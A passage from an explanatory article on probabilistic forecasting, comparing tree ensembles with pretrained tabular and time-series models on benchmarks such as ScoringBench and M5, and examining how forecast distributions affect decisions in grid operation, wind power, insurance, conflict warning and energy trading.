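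A weighted CRPS can fit the shop's needs better. It multiplies the pinball loss at each level τ by a weight before averaging. A weight of τ² emphasises high quantiles, and (1 − τ)² emphasises low ones. *ScoringBench* includes both versions.

Such disagreements also occur with real forecasts. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rankings under two proper scores had a correlation of only 0.15. In Besher and colleagues' comparison of forecasting methods, preferences between models differed substantially depending on whether the criterion was calibration, sharpness or accuracy.

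Training a model on the score used to evaluate it does not guarantee the best result on that score. *ScoringBench* includes 20 versions of one pretrained model, each trained further with a different loss. On the 90% interval score, the version trained on that score had a mean rank of 15.5 (lower is better), while a version trained on a logarithmic relative of the CRPS had a mean rank of 10.7. With limited data, the loss affects how well a model learns as well as what it is optimized for, so users have to test each training loss with the score they plan to use.

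### The M5 competition

The best-known test of tree ensembles as probabilistic forecasters is the M5 competition of 2020, which used daily sales data from Walmart. One track scored point forecasts, and the other scored forecasts of nine quantiles of each outcome: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. Januschowski and colleagues report that gradient boosting won both tracks. The leading teams used the boosting software without changing its code and put their effort into inputs, tuning and averaging several models. For the quantiles, they either trained with the pinball loss or added the spread of past errors to a point forecast.

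Januschowski and colleagues later compared several methods at the most detailed level of the data, where sales are sparsest. They also turned the winning point forecasts into distributions using the level set forecaster, which groups past cases with similar forecasts. The table shows weighted pinball losses (lower is better) for four of the nine quantiles and the mean of all nine.

| Quantile level | Winner, quantile track | Level set forecaster | DeepAR, default | DeepAR, count distribution |
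|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.705 |
| 0.975 | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.430 | 0.202 |
| 0.995 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.310 | 0.074 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.440 | 0.347 |

On the mean, the level set forecaster came within 6% of the winner without further tuning, and at this level of detail it would have beaten two of the top five entries. It was weakest in the upper tail. Its loss was 4% higher than the winner's at the median, 20% at the 0.975 quantile and 57% at the 0.995 quantile, where it did worse than all five.

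Grouping past cases may explain part of this gap. In a group of 100 outcomes, the 0.995 quantile is the largest outcome, so one unusual day determines it. Losses at extreme levels are small, so the whole gap at the 0.995 quantile raises the mean of the nine losses by only 1%. A shop that holds stock for its busiest days should therefore look at the loss for the quantile it uses.

The only setting that greatly improved DeepAR, the neural model in the table, was its assumed distribution. With its default, the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, its loss at the 0.995 quantile was more than five times the winner's. Switching to the negative binomial, a distribution for counts, brought its mean loss within about 3% of the winner's.

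### Pretrained tabular models against trees

Since then, the strongest rivals of tree ensembles on tabular data have been pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks already trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. To make a forecast, the user gives the network the training rows and a new row together, and it returns a predictive distribution without further training. TabPFN returns a histogram, and TabICL returns a list of quantiles.

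*ScoringBench* compares 51 such models, both neural networks and tree ensembles, on 101 data sets. It ranks the models on each data set from 1 (best) to 51 (worst). The table shows mean ranks over all data sets from the snapshot of 8 September 2026.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Squared error of the point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular (pretrained) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
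| RealMLP (tuned neural network) | 25.7 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| CatBoost, quantiles | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| XGBoost, several outputs per leaf | 39.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| FlexCode with a random forest | 39.6 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| NGBoost | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| XGBoostLSS, normal distribution | 42.1 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| BART | 46.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |

The pretrained models lead by a wide margin on all three scores, and Landsgesell and colleagues find that the top group's lead over baselines such as XGBoostLSS is statistically significant. But mean ranks exaggerate the gap, because 28 of the 51 entries are pretrained models or versions of them with extra training. A tree ensemble that loses narrowly to all 28 can't rank higher than 29th. The ranks therefore show that the pretrained models usually win, but not by how much.

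The ranking of the tree ensembles depends on the score. Among them, CatBoost has the best mean rank for CRPS and point forecasts, and NGBoost has the best for 90% intervals. NGBoost may do better on intervals because it assumes a normal distribution, which steadies its estimates of the outer quantiles when data are scarce. But the differences between the two are not statistically significant. Their mean ranks never differ by more than about 4, and the benchmark's test requires a difference of about 8.

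Several choices in the design may have favoured the pretrained models:

- Each model trained on at most 2,400 rows. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that this may help pretrained models slightly, since boosted trees can't use the larger data sets on which they improve. When they varied the cap on training and test rows together between 1,000 and 8,000, the rankings changed little, but retailers often have millions of rows.
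- The benchmark fills in missing values and turns categories into integers before any model sees them. Boosted trees can often handle both themselves.
- The 51 entries include no quantile regression forest or distributional random forest, so the benchmark cannot rank those methods.

The tests also split the rows at random, so they measure how well a model predicts rows scattered among those it was trained on. This is easier than forecasting next month from data that end today.

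### What happens with more training data

Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, varied the number of training rows from 50 to 20,000 on up to 39 data sets. Their main measure was the CDE loss, a proper score for densities:

CDE loss = area under *f*(*x*)² − 2 × *f*(*y*)

where *f* is the predicted density and *y* the outcome. A forecast scores well if its density is high at the outcome, while the first term penalises density that is concentrated in the wrong place. Izbicki and Rodrigues tuned most of the competing methods on this loss and used three pretrained models with their default settings.

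With 1,000 training rows, a pretrained model was best on 36 of the 39 data sets. The three pretrained models had mean ranks between 2.1 and 2.6, compared with 8.7 for FlexCode with a random forest and 9.1 for XGBoost-style boosting with a separate model for each of 49 quantile levels. With only 50 rows, one of the pretrained models, TabICL, did worse than a simple linear model with Student's t errors, though the other two still led.

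Only 16 of the data sets could supply 20,000 rows. With that many rows, pretrained models were best on 12 of the 16, and their mean ranks were 2.7 to 3.4, against 4.4 for the best competitor. More data therefore narrowed the gap, but the closest competitors were all neural networks.

The CDE loss puts methods that predict quantiles at a disadvantage, because converting quantiles to a density requires interpolating between them and taking the slope, which gives a rough result. TabICL predicts quantiles, and its mean rank at 20,000 rows was 2.9 on the CDE loss but 1.7, the best of all, on the CRPS. The boosted quantile models' predictions were converted the same way, so their rank on the CDE loss may understate their quality too. But the three pretrained models still took the first three places on the CRPS at every sample size.

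The pretrained models did less well on calibration. From 5,000 rows upwards, the two TabPFN models ranked seventh to ninth on the evenness of their PIT levels. The best calibrated model was typically a neural network trained on each data set, whose forecast is a mixture of several normal distributions. A model can thus have the best CRPS and still produce probabilities that need correction, because its sharpness can outweigh its miscalibration in the score.

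The study also includes one much larger test, in which the models estimated the distances of galaxies from their brightness in five colours. TabPFN could use only 50,000 galaxies, but it beat every competitor on the CDE loss and the CRPS, including those that trained on all 500,000. One competitor was a boosted-tree method that astronomers had developed for this task.

Two of the exceptions matter for users of tree ensembles. On a table with 20,000 rows and 384 columns, both TabPFN models ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. On Black Friday purchase data, where the outcomes cluster on certain values, a network that predicts a probability for each of many bins beat TabPFN even with 20,000 rows. Daily unit sales also cluster on small whole numbers, so the average results may not apply to them.

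Izbicki and Rodrigues did not test NGBoost, XGBoostLSS or quantile regression forests. *ScoringBench* covers the first two, and its results support the same conclusion. Neither benchmark compares quantile regression forests or distributional random forests with the pretrained models.

### Time series

Unlike those two benchmarks, *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of the future, using 54 energy series such as national electricity demand, wind power and market prices. It compared pretrained time-series models with XGBoost and random forests, usually for one to three days ahead in steps of 15 minutes. Each model made forecasts from 35 successive starting points in a period after the training data. The weather inputs were forecasts that would have been available at the time, so no model used later information.

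The tree ensembles had several advantages over the pretrained models. They trained on each series' full history, while the pretrained models received only a recent stretch of at most 8,000 steps. Obermeier and colleagues also selected the ensembles' lag features and other inputs and ran 250 tuning trials for each quantile. The table shows the median error of the point forecasts, measured as the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the outcomes.

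| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 (pretrained) | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | 0.611 |
| Random forest | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's point forecasts of energy data were significantly better than those of both tree methods. This evidence is strong, and it agrees with Ansari and colleagues' results against CatBoost and LightGBM.

The evidence about distributions is much weaker. Obermeier and colleagues also ranked the models by CRPS, with similar results, but they warn about two of the tree methods. They trained a separate random forest for each quantile level using squared error, so every forest estimated the mean, and the "quantiles" differed only because the forests had different settings. One version of XGBoost also used squared error and returned the same number at every level, so its CRPS is just an absolute error. A quantile regression forest might have scored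 much better. Only the standard version of XGBoost, with its separately trained quantile models, allows a meaningful comparison of distributions.

The ranking of pretrained models also depends on the score. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) updates its ranking as new data arrive and reports how often each model beats the others. TimesFM-2.5 had the highest win rate on squared error, at 0.68, just ahead of TiRex and Chronos-2, while Chronos-2 had the highest on the CRPS, at 0.63. The CRPS ranking covers eight pretrained models and no tree ensembles, so it can help a user choose among pretrained models but not decide whether to replace a boosted tree ensemble with one.

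Public data sets are also risky because a pretrained model may have seen the test series, or closely related ones, during training. The best protection is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. Obermeier and colleagues point to a live platform, TS-Arena, that does this and began with energy data, but it does not yet offer a systematic comparison with XGBoost or random forests.

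## Where forecast uncertainty changes decisions in practice

A better forecast score helps a grid operator or an insurer only if it leads to better decisions, and few studies of tree ensembles check whether it does. The table lists six practical uses. Researchers measured the financial results of the decisions only for the last one.

| Use | Decision | Costly error | Forecast needed | What researchers measured |
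|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power flows between Norway and Denmark | Which balancing bids to activate or block | Overloaded lines, or needless precautions | Interval for each quarter-hour | Interval score |
| Offshore wind | How much power to sell a day ahead | Selling far more or less than the farm produces | Distribution for each hour | Point error and CRPS |
| Peak electricity demand | When to relieve a local grid | A missed peak | High quantile | Error at peak times |
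| Armed conflict | Where to act early | A missed outbreak | Chance of deaths, and how many | CRPS and other scores |
| Insurance | Premiums and reserves | Premiums too low, or unexpectedly large claims | Mean for premiums, distribution for reserves | Coverage, CRPS and totals |
| Wind and solar trading | How much power to sell a day ahead | Selling far more or less than the plants produce | Mean output and mean price gap | Revenue |

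### Intervals that follow conditions on the grid

Statnett, which operates Norway's power grid, uses software that looks for power lines about to overload. The software can activate bids in a balancing market to relieve a line, or block bids that would make the overload worse. It must allow for the flow on the cables to Denmark, but part of that flow depends on the same market, which clears a few minutes after the software first runs. Statnett therefore forecasts this part and uses a prediction interval to create several scenarios. If the interval is too narrow, the software may miss an overload. If it is too wide, Statnett pays for precautions against flows that won't occur.

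In a 2026 blog post, Statnett compared ten ways to build an 80% interval on about 58 days of test data. The table shows seven of them, plus an interval that runs from one physical limit of the cables to the other. Lower scores are better, and the score rises by 10 points for every megawatt (MW) the flow falls outside the interval.

| Interval | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
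| Errors on held-out data | 175 | 80% | 301 |
| Errors from the last five hours | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Split conformal | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| LightGBM with pinball loss | 151 | 80% | 218 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 155 | 81% | 218 |
| Bayesian neural network, skewed distribution | 180 | 76% | 308 |
| Physical limits of the cables | 304 | 100% | 304 |

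The intervals differ mainly in how their widths respond to conditions. Sometimes the cables have no spare capacity for imports, so the flow can only be zero or an export. Fixed-width intervals still include imports at those times, and they are too narrow when the cables have plenty of capacity in both directions. Their coverage is exactly on target, but they score barely better than using the physical limits as the interval, which requires no model.

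Intervals based on recent errors adjust too late when forecast accuracy changes. On one June day, the forecasts matched the flow perfectly from about 6:30, but the interval didn't narrow until about 11:30, when the larger errors had dropped out of the five-hour window. Scaling a conformal interval by the predicted error solves the timing problem, but the interval still extends equally far on both sides of the forecast. If the forecast is already at the import limit, the flows in the upper half of the interval are impossible.

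LightGBM with pinball loss estimates the two ends of each interval separately, so it can produce lopsided intervals. One end often lies at zero, because the direction of the flow is easier to predict than its size. Clipping the intervals to the physical limits improved the score further, from 218 to 214. The conformal correction moved each end by only 2 MW, since coverage was already right.

The Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, did poorly partly because its point forecasts were off by 66 MW on average, compared with about 49 MW for LightGBM. Statnett doesn't report how many overloads or how much spending the better intervals would have prevented.

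### Offshore wind and the shape of the distribution

Wind farm output also can't fall below zero or exceed the farm's capacity. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the hourly output of all nine Belgian offshore wind farms a day ahead. It uses data from 2021 to 2023 for training and data from 2024 for testing.

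They compared three methods that use boosted trees: conformalized quantile regression, NGBoost with a normal distribution, and a diffusion model called Treeffuser. During training, Treeffuser adds random noise to past outcomes, and boosted trees learn to remove it, given the weather forecasts. To make a forecast, Treeffuser starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Repeating this 50 times gives 50 possible outputs for the same hour.

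The table gives errors as a percentage of each farm's capacity, averaged over the farms. The power curve converts forecast wind speed into output, and the wake model also allows for turbines slowing the wind behind them.

| Model | Average error of the point forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve | 16.9% | – |
| Wake model | 11.9% | – |
| Gaussian process | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| NGBoost, normal distribution | 8.5% | 6.0% |
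| Conformalized quantile regression | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Treeffuser | 8.0% | 5.6% |

Treeffuser gave the best probabilistic forecasts. Its point forecasts, the medians of its distributions, had errors 53% lower than the power curve's and 33% lower than the wake model's. Its lead over quantile regression was small, with a difference in average error of about half a megawatt for a typical 250 MW farm. Treeffuser also needed tuning, because with its default settings it overfitted the training data and its CRPS was no better than NGBoost's.

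NGBoost's weakness was the normal distribution, which assigns probability to negative output when the wind is barely strong enough to turn the blades. In light winds, its CRPS was 1.4% of capacity, compared with 0.6% for Treeffuser.

The choice of weather data mattered more than the choice among these methods. Using five weather forecasts instead of one reduced Treeffuser's average error by 17%. An operator with a single weather forecast would probably gain more by buying others than by switching from NGBoost to a diffusion model. Bruninx and colleagues had too little data to assess winds strong enough to shut down the turbines, although such winds cause the largest day-ahead errors.

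### Forecasting peaks in demand

A local power grid operator needs to know a day ahead when demand might strain a substation or cable. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) compared point forecasts from LightGBM and XGBoost with quantile forecasts from pretrained Chronos models. It used demand data from 115 Swiss postcode areas, 387 British substations and 485 British low-voltage feeders, the cables that serve individual streets.

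For Chronos-2, the best of the models, the researchers chose the 0.65 quantile for postcode areas and the 0.70 quantile for substations and feeders, because these reduced errors at peaks without adding much error at other times. By the newsvendor rule, the 0.70 quantile suits an operator who loses 2.3 times as much from an under-forecast as from an over-forecast of the same size. An operator with more to lose from an overload would need a higher quantile.

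The table shows average errors as a percentage of each series' recent near-maximum demand. Peaks are times when demand reached at least 80% of that level. The simple average is the mean demand at the same time of day over the past seven days.

| Grid level | LightGBM, peaks | Chronos-2, peaks | LightGBM, all times | Chronos-2, all times | Simple average, all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode areas | 8.0 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
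| Substations | 11.3 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Feeders | 17.3 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Chronos-2 was clearly better at peaks, but the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from using a quantile, because the models and their data also differ. Chronos-2 received the latest 90 days before each forecast, whereas the trees were trained once per season on an earlier 90-day block. For example, the autumn 2024 forecasts came from trees trained on the previous winter. The trees were also a weak baseline, since over all times they did worse than the simple average at every grid level. Training LightGBM on recent data with pinball loss at level 0.70 would be a fairer test.

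Errors at peaks can also mislead, because evaluators pick those times after they know the outcome. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 each day. If they score only the days when demand was 120, a forecast of 120 every day looks perfect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues guard against this by also reporting errors at other times.

### Conflict forecasts, where almost every outcome is zero

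Conflict forecasters hope to warn policymakers early enough to prevent violence. A forecast mean of one death a month could describe either frequent small clashes or a 1% chance of 100 deaths, and the median is usually zero.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* describes forecasts of monthly deaths in 13,110 map cells covering Africa and the Middle East. Because fewer than 0.4% of the outcomes in the training data are above zero, the researchers use two models. A random forest or XGBoost model estimates the chance of any deaths, and a second model, trained only on cases with deaths, estimates how many there would be. If the chance is 5%, the forecast consists of 950 zeros and 50 random draws from the second model. The software selected the second model from a quantile regression forest, a distributional random forest and NGBoost, and it selected NGBoost in 75% of the models that covered the whole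 region.

These forecasts beat simple benchmarks in nearly every comparison from 2018 to 2023 and later ranked first at this level of detail in a live competition. The margins were small. The model for the whole region improved the CRPS by 10% in 2018 but only 1% in 2022, compared with forecasting zero deaths everywhere.

The small margins partly reflect the data. If a forecaster always predicts zero, the average CRPS is the average number of deaths, so a few extremely violent months dominate it. To find out what a small improvement means, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced the correct forecasts for 10% of the violent cases with zeros and added as many false alarms elsewhere. This raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. The real forecasts beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, which in this simulation corresponds to catching roughly 3% to 4% more of the violent cases.

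Among countries with violence, the model had the best average rank of the six methods. Among all countries, it came fifth on the CRPS, because it gives even peaceful places a small chance of deaths and so scores slightly worse there than a forecast of zero. The countries with violence matter more for a warning system. But the model was better at predicting where violence would occur than when, and it missed some outbreaks. For one cell in Cameroon, more than 99% of the draws were zero before a significant number of people died. The researchers measured only forecast scores, so it is unknown whether the warnings would help anyone prevent violence.

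### Insuring one claim or a whole portfolio

An insurer needs the mean cost of claims to set premiums and a distribution to judge how large a single claim might be. In *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, Chevalier and Côté (2025) compared boosting methods on five data sets of claim counts and five of claim sizes. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the actual claim size in Belgian motor insurance.

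| Model | Lognormal distribution | Gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one spread parameter | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| XGBoost, one spread parameter | 6.8% | 96.3% |
| XGBoostLSS, spread parameter varies | 95.3% | 96.7% |

XGBoost's coverage of 6.8% came from combining that model with the lognormal distribution, and choosing another distribution would have been enough to fix it. XGBoost covered 96% with the gamma distribution, and the linear model, which also used a single spread parameter, covered 98% with the lognormal. The low coverage is therefore not a strong reason to switch to probabilistic boosting. Even XGBoostLSS did not get the whole shape right, and its 50% intervals contained only 28% to 30% of claims.

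A more flexible distribution sometimes made calibration worse. Chevalier and Côté tested a distribution for the number of claims with a dispersion parameter, which controls how much the counts vary around their mean. Boosting methods that let this parameter vary between policyholders had worse average ranks for calibration than those that used one value for everyone. Chevalier and Côté suggest that an insurer needs several observations to recognise unusual variation, so it may be better to estimate the dispersion for large groups.

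To forecast the total cost of many independent policies, an insurer needs little more than an accurate mean. Suppose each policy has a 5% chance of a claim of 4,000. The expected cost per policy is 200, and the standard deviation is 872, more than four times as large. For 100,000 policies, the expected total is 20 million and the standard deviation is only about 276,000, or 1.4%. Underestimating the mean by 5%, however, would leave the insurer 1 million short, so bias is a bigger concern here than random variation.

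On all five data sets for the number of claims, CatBoost's predicted total was within 2% of the actual total, but LightGBM's was between 12% and 54% too low, even after a correction based on the training data. A full distribution around LightGBM's means would have the same bias.

The calculation also fails if claims are not independent, as when a hailstorm damages thousands of cars at once. An insurer that covers many cars in one city needs a distribution for its total claims.

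### Whether better forecasts earn more money

Energy trading gives a more direct test, because it turns each decision into revenue. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, describe a contest in which teams forecast and sold power from British wind and solar plants, using real prices but not real trades. For three months, each team submitted nine quantiles of the next day's output for every half-hour and decided how much power to sell in advance. If a team sold *x* and the plants produced *y*, its revenue was

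*x* × day-ahead price + (*y* − *x*) × [imbalance price − 0.07 × (*y* − *x*)]

The imbalance price is what the team receives for surplus power or pays for a shortfall. The factor 0.07 represents the effect of the team's own imbalance on that price, and it makes the penalty for a miss grow with the square of its size. Selling slightly more changes revenue at the rate

day-ahead price − imbalance price + 0.14 × (*y* − *x*)

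The best sale makes the average of this rate zero:

*x* = mean of *y* − (mean imbalance price − mean day-ahead price) / 0.14

If a team expects 500 units of output and an imbalance price £7 below the day-ahead price, it should sell 550 units. Uncertainty about output lowers expected revenue but doesn't change this choice, so point forecasts of output and the price difference are enough.

The results fit this analysis. The team that came second in trading mostly sold its median forecast. The winner, SVK, used CatBoost to forecast quantiles of output, but trained a separate boosted model to predict the best amount to sell. SVK and two other teams each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by always selling their median. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (2025) describes how one of these teams combined its output forecasts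 with forecasts of the price gap.

Among the better teams, each one-unit reduction in a forecast's average pinball loss, about 4% of a typical score, was correlated with about £180,000 more revenue, though teams with good forecasts may also have been better traders. A team that knew the output perfectly and sold exactly that amount would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than SVK. Perfect decisions, which also require knowing the prices, would have earned £105.2 million, so most of the remaining gain depended on knowing the prices.

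A trader who must limit losses still needs a distribution. SVK lost at least £591 in each of its worst 5% of half-hours, while the second-placed team lost at least £43 in each of its own. The rule for the best sale does not account for this difference because it uses only average revenue.

The rule also changes if traders assume that they don't affect prices. Without the factor 0.07, revenue changes linearly with the amount sold, so the best choice is to sell either nothing or the plant's full capacity. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) tested this all-or-nothing strategy on Belgian data, accounting for the effect on prices, and found that it lost money in the long run. A strategy that limited the risk earned significantly more than selling the point forecast, so planning for uncertainty improved the decision in this case.

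A more accurate distribution doesn't always lead to much better decisions. In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, Nitka and Weron (2023) combined forecasts of German power prices in two ways, with equal weights and with weights chosen to minimise the CRPS. The CRPS-based weights gave significantly more accurate distributions, but did not increase profits enough to justify the extra computation.

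Distributions also matter less when a decision is cheap to reverse. In Britain, traders can correct a day-ahead sale in later markets, although the competition left those markets out. If a correction costs little, a trader can sell the amount in the point forecast today and adjust it when a better forecast arrives.

### What people do with a distribution

Several teams in the competition submitted nine quantiles and then usually sold the median. Under the contest's rules, ignoring the spread of output did not reduce their average revenue, but ignoring the expected price gap did. In other settings, people may ignore or misread a distribution that would have changed their decision.

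Bents, von Bremen and colleagues (2023), in *ProPower*, report that the energy sector still makes limited use of probabilistic forecasts, partly because of how it makes decisions. IEA Wind (2024), an international research programme on wind energy, lists scepticism, misinterpretation and reluctance among the barriers to using them.

*Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021) describes forecasting games used to study how people use such forecasts. In one game, players decided whether to sell all or only half of an offshore wind farm's power before a possible storm. Turbines shut down in very strong winds, in this game above 25 metres per second. Selling half had a higher expected payoff if the chance of a shutdown was above 33%, and selling everything was better if the chance was lower.

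A point forecast of the wind speed doesn't show the chance that the wind will exceed the shutdown speed of 25 metres per second. Percentile lines do, but the player has to work it out from them. If the 70th percentile is 24 metres per second, for example, the chance of a shutdown is below 30%, so the player should sell everything. A player who looks only at the highest line may see it above the shutdown speed and sell half. Printing the chance of a shutdown next to the chart would remove the need to work it out.

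Of the 105 participants, 70% had an equal or better final result with the probabilistic forecasts and 30% did worse, according to IEA Wind (2021). The 70% includes ties, so it doesn't show how many participants gained. A worse result doesn't prove that a participant misread the forecast, because a good decision can still turn out badly in a single storm.

Forecasters can also pick the relevant number for their users, as the whaling scientists did with the 5th percentile. *Wind energy forecasting challenges for its operational management* recommends making forecasts probabilistic even if the user receives only a single number.
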